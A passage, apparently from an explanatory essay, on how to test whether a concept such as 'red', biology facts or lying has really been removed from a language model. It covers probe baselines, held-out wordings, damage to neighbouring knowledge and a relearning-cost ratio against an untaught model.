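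They also need a fair baseline. A probe could pick out the token "red" in Fraser's model even if the model had never learned what red is, because its states lie on a sphere, and a flat cut can always separate one point on a sphere from all the others. A better test trains a probe to read colour values from the other 215 colours and then uses it to predict red's. Guo and colleagues similarly trained probes on the athletes whose facts they had kept and applied those probes to the rest.

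The test should include wordings that were not used in either the labeling or the removal. For red, these could be hex codes, and for lying, new subjects and new ways of misleading someone. The form of the question also matters. After RMU, the smaller model in the study by Suslik and colleagues gave correct free-form answers to only 7.3% of questions about the erased concepts, but chose the right option on 43.4% of multiple-choice questions. Guessing accounts for 25 points of the second figure, and the rest is knowledge that the free-form test missed.

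Developers should measure damage to related knowledge separately, because it can go unnoticed in general tests. The same RMU model scored 50.3% on a broad knowledge test, against 54.8% for a model changed only by adding noise to its concept embeddings. On free-form questions about neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels when the target was Harry Potter, the scores were 46.0% and 78.4%. For an anchored model, the developer should choose some neighbours by their cosine with the anchor and others by meaning, since a concept can be close in meaning without being close in angle.

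Finally, the test should measure the cost of relearning against a model that never learned the concept. A simple measure is

R = (examples the treated model needs) / (examples the untaught model needs)

with both models reaching the same level on questions outside the retraining data. If the untaught model needs 10,000 examples and the treated one needs 500, R is 0.05, and most of the ability was still there. An R close to 1 is what real removal should give. The baseline is essential, because some relearning is just ordinary learning. A model that has seen half the equations with red can work out the other half whether or not it once knew them. Guo and colleagues excluded one of their tasks from the relearning test for this reason. They had changed every basketball player's sport, so a model retrained on half of the players could simply guess "basketball" for the others.

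An untaught model, one trained without the concept, is easy to produce for red, and filtering the training data can approximate one for biology. It is hardly possible for lying, because nobody could remove every lie from a training corpus, and a model trained without any lies would differ in many other ways. Researchers studying lying would therefore have to rely more on the other three checks.

A developer could measure how much of any failure comes from weak labels by training a second anchored model with the correct tokens marked and running the same tests on both. Fraser has already made this comparison for placing red, and his labels on whole lines worked as well as the marked positions. The comparison is more demanding for removal, because a model can look well anchored at the token that triggered the label while other carriers of the concept remain untouched.
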